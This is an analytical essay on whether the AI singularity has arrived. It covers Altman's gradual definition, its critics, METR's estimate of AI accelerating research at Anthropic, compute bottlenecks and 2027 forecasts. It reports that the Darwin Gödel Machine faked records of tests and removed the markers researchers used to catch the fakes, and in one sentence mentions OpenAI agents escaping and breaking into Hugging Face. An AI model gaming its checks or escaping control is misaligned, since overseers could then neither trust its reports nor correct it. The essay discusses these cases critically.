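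In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) replied that these were two different ideas. The traditional singularity was the claim that machines would improve too fast for anyone to predict the future. Altman's merge was about human intelligence speeding up, and it assumed that the machines would want to bring people along. Altman's examples support Hudson. Someone who can't stop scrolling through a feed has not become more intelligent, and seems closer to losing control than to merging with machines.

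In June 2025 Altman returned to the term "singularity" in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". Researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he noted that this was not the same as AI rewriting its own code unaided. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also predicted that AI would probably produce novel insights in 2026, which it did that year in mathematics.

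Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and he expected it to be "hugely positive". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* recounts that Musk had been saying much the same since January.

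Other industry leaders were more careful. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Amodei prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March that human-level AI had in effect arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

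### What a gradual definition gains and loses

Defining the singularity as a gradual process fits the way societies change. The industrial revolution, for example, did not begin on a particular day. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside laboratories could take much longer to reach daily life, because companies must reorganise their work and governments must acquire expertise. People who expect one dramatic moment might therefore not recognise the transformation while it is happening.

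This makes the claim hard to refute, and Altman does not describe anything that would show he was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that on Altman's view, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman's essay makes this worse by describing how "wonders become routine", because both amazement at a new system and indifference to it then support him.

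We can check a claim that a gradual change has happened if we know what the result is like. No single moment turns day into night, but anyone who says at noon that it is night is mistaken. Altman describes a gradual singularity without making clear how much has to change before it counts as one.

He also argues that an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly had used the same fact against Kurzweil, with his example of Benjamin Franklin in 1800. If living on a smooth exponential curve puts people in the singularity, Franklin was in it too. To show that the singularity has begun, Altman needs something that distinguishes 2026 from 1800, and the best candidate is AI that speeds up its own development.

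Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that people might cross into the singularity without noticing, The Week reports. This means that ordinary life in 2026 is not evidence for or against Altman's position. The event horizon is still a poor metaphor for that position because it is a point of no return, and two of Altman's remarks assume that people can still change course. In the July podcast, he said the curve could still "go one way or the other", or words very close to that, and in November he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people.

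Altman's gentle version keeps the reading of the singularity as a goal and drops most of the other two. He expects the coming years to feel "impressive but manageable", whereas Vinge described a point where our models must be discarded. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, arguing that by default it would not be. Vinge would probably have objected differently, since he thought progress without superhuman minds would bring technical riches but no singularity.

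### Older definitions and the critics

The claim is false by Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because no existing system far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through several definitions and found that the world met none of them. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he also listed ten things that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counted at most two that AI could do. That count predates the autumn's results in mathematics, so it may now be too low, but success in mathematics alone cannot meet Good's definition.

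Marcus also denied that the singularity has begun in the sense of technology escaping human control. He argued that people can still shut AI down and that they keep developing it mainly out of greed. He is right that they can shut down any single system, but it is less clear that they could shut down all of them, because rival companies and countries would have to agree.

In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), the university's Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that today's AI cannot make itself more intelligent. They explain that training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model learns nothing permanent while people are using it, so people have to start another training run to improve it.

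The point about frozen weights is correct, but it does not refute Good. He imagined machines designing other machines, and a model whose own weights never change could still design a better successor. A stronger objection is that people start each training run, so the loop still depends on them.

Riemer and Peter also deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake people. AI drafts contracts better than nearly all people but fails at things any child can do. This counts against saying simply that machines are cleverer than people, but a feedback loop requires machines to be good at AI research, not generally superior to people. Chalmers recognised this when he restated his argument in terms of particular abilities.

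Several people who take the singularity seriously think it has not arrived. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Shivam reports that Stuart Russell doubts even Altman believes the threshold has passed, because Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Of the experts whose views Shivam collected, only James Barrat agreed with Altman. Barrat cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

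### Whether AI is improving AI

Recursive self-improvement is the part of the claim that evidence can test most directly. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an early, small-scale experiment with the "Darwin Gödel Machine", a program that wrote software and also rewrote its own code. The researchers tested it, had it study records of its performance and told it to make one change. They then tested the new version and added it to an archive, from which the program could pick any earlier version to improve next. After 80 generations, its score on a standard coding test had risen from 20% to 50%.

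These improvements also worked when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the program had become better at using the underlying model without improving the model itself. This is real self-improvement, but someone else still has to do the most expensive part of the work, which is training a new model.

The evidence at Anthropic comes from everyday work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, according to Shivam's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that the figure was below 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also reported that each contributor now adds eight times as much code a day as before AI.

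Neither figure measures the speed of research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI now does 80% of it instantly, she saves 40% of her time and works about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did all the coding, she would still work only twice as fast, because the rest of her job would take as long as before. Counting lines also makes AI look more useful than it is if its code is longer than necessary. METR researcher Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that individual researchers have more than doubled their output, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

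*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot saves a lot of time on a tree full of low fruit. Once those apples are gone, progress depends on how fast people can pick the high ones, unless the next robot is taller. Counting the apples the robot has picked does not show which of these situations applies.

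A gain on one task can far exceed the overall gain. In one of its own tests, Anthropic asked its model Mythos Preview to make training code run faster. Shivam reports an average speedup of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled human, but nobody thinks the company as a whole became 52 times faster.

### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the best evidence on a whole company. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied training data, computing use and the scores of unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews with staff.

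The main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many tests. According to the result quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. METR also considered the other evidence and judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

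METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but they do not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, the other causes alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.2, and AI raised it the rest of the way to 1.9.

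The estimate has serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd supports such caution by citing an earlier METR study, which found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Todd, writing before the new report, also cited an outside estimate that AI had multiplied researchers' productivity by about 1.6, at a time when Anthropic's own staff were reporting a fourfold gain.

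Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the cuts leave the public unable to check the most important number in the debate.

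Even if the figure is exactly right, it describes a single change of pace, with scores rising roughly twice as fast from around October 2025. A self-sustaining explosion would need the pace to keep increasing, with each increase helping to cause the next. This change could be the start of that, or it could be the effect of a useful new tool whose benefits level off. A second doubling of the pace within the next year would be much stronger evidence for Altman's claim than the first, and a return to the old pace would be evidence against it.

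### What people still decide

People still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing centres, according to Axios. They also decide when to begin a training run, how much to spend on it and whether to release the model.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much AI can do between those decisions. Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best available one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But Shivam notes that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models were still much weaker at choosing their own goals. According to McCandlish's summary, METR likewise found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

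Choosing goals gives people control only if they can tell whether the machine has met them. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked records of tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. They caught this because they could see every change to the code in a record the program could not alter. Checking millions of lines of new code this way would take far more people, or other AIs that somebody would have to trust.

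### Whether computing would hold back the loop

AI researchers need both ideas and computers to test them on. If a company's AI does a hundred times as much thinking but the company has no more computing power for experiments, the new ideas may have to wait to be tested. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace this computing power. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus used for the whole economy, and the threshold is again 1.

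A standard formula for research effort is

E = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where C is computing for experiments and L is thinking, by people or AI. The table holds computing at 1 and shows what happens to research effort as the amount of thinking grows. The equal weights are an invented simplification.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
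| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double research effort. If σ is 2, there is no such ceiling.

This makes METR's result harder to interpret, because the doubling alone doesn't show how far the acceleration has gone. In the table's terms, if σ is 2, research effort reaches 1.9 with about three times as much thinking, and the acceleration has hardly begun. If σ is 0.5, reaching 1.9 takes nineteen times as much thinking, and the acceleration is almost over.

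Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got different answers depending on how they modelled experiments. When they counted all research computing alike, thinking and computing were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which means each realistic experiment requires more computing, the two were complements, and a shortage of computing could hold back an intelligence explosion. Which result is right depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The data cannot settle this, because they cover only four companies in years when people did nearly all the thinking.

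*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) works through several simple models of AI accelerating its own development. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, summarised by Riley Harris, the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that any such loop could run for long. Good ideas get harder to find, and doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single stubborn bottleneck can hold up everything else, and physical resources run out. Even when computing power grows exponentially, performance often improves only linearly, as it has in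 computer chess.

Thorstad's example of chips is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because chip companies needed decades to find and train eighteen times as many researchers, whereas an AI company can copy a capable model as often as its computers allow. But more copies do not help if there is too little computing power, so this reply addresses Thorstad's first reason but not his second. His argument is strongest against those who treat one year of doubled progress as proof of a runaway process. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because a loop that stopped after three or four more doublings could still change people's lives enormously.

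### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In February, a simple model by Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Forecasts have since moved earlier. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the earliest forecast among them gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

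Other forecasters give similar dates. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's recent burst of progress is temporary, both will probably be wrong.

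On the same day as the AI Futures update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

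The two forecasts could both come true, since one is about what AI can do and the other is about how the world uses it. An AI company might have superhuman AI researchers in 2028 while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy a system released the year before. On Altman's gradual definition, the singularity would then be well under way, even though most patients would have noticed little change.

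Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest for uses of AI that need permission, training and trust. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. An AI company that uses its own models for research can also change its working methods whenever it likes. Slow institutions would therefore delay many of AI's benefits more than its dangers, and might make people think they had more time than they did.
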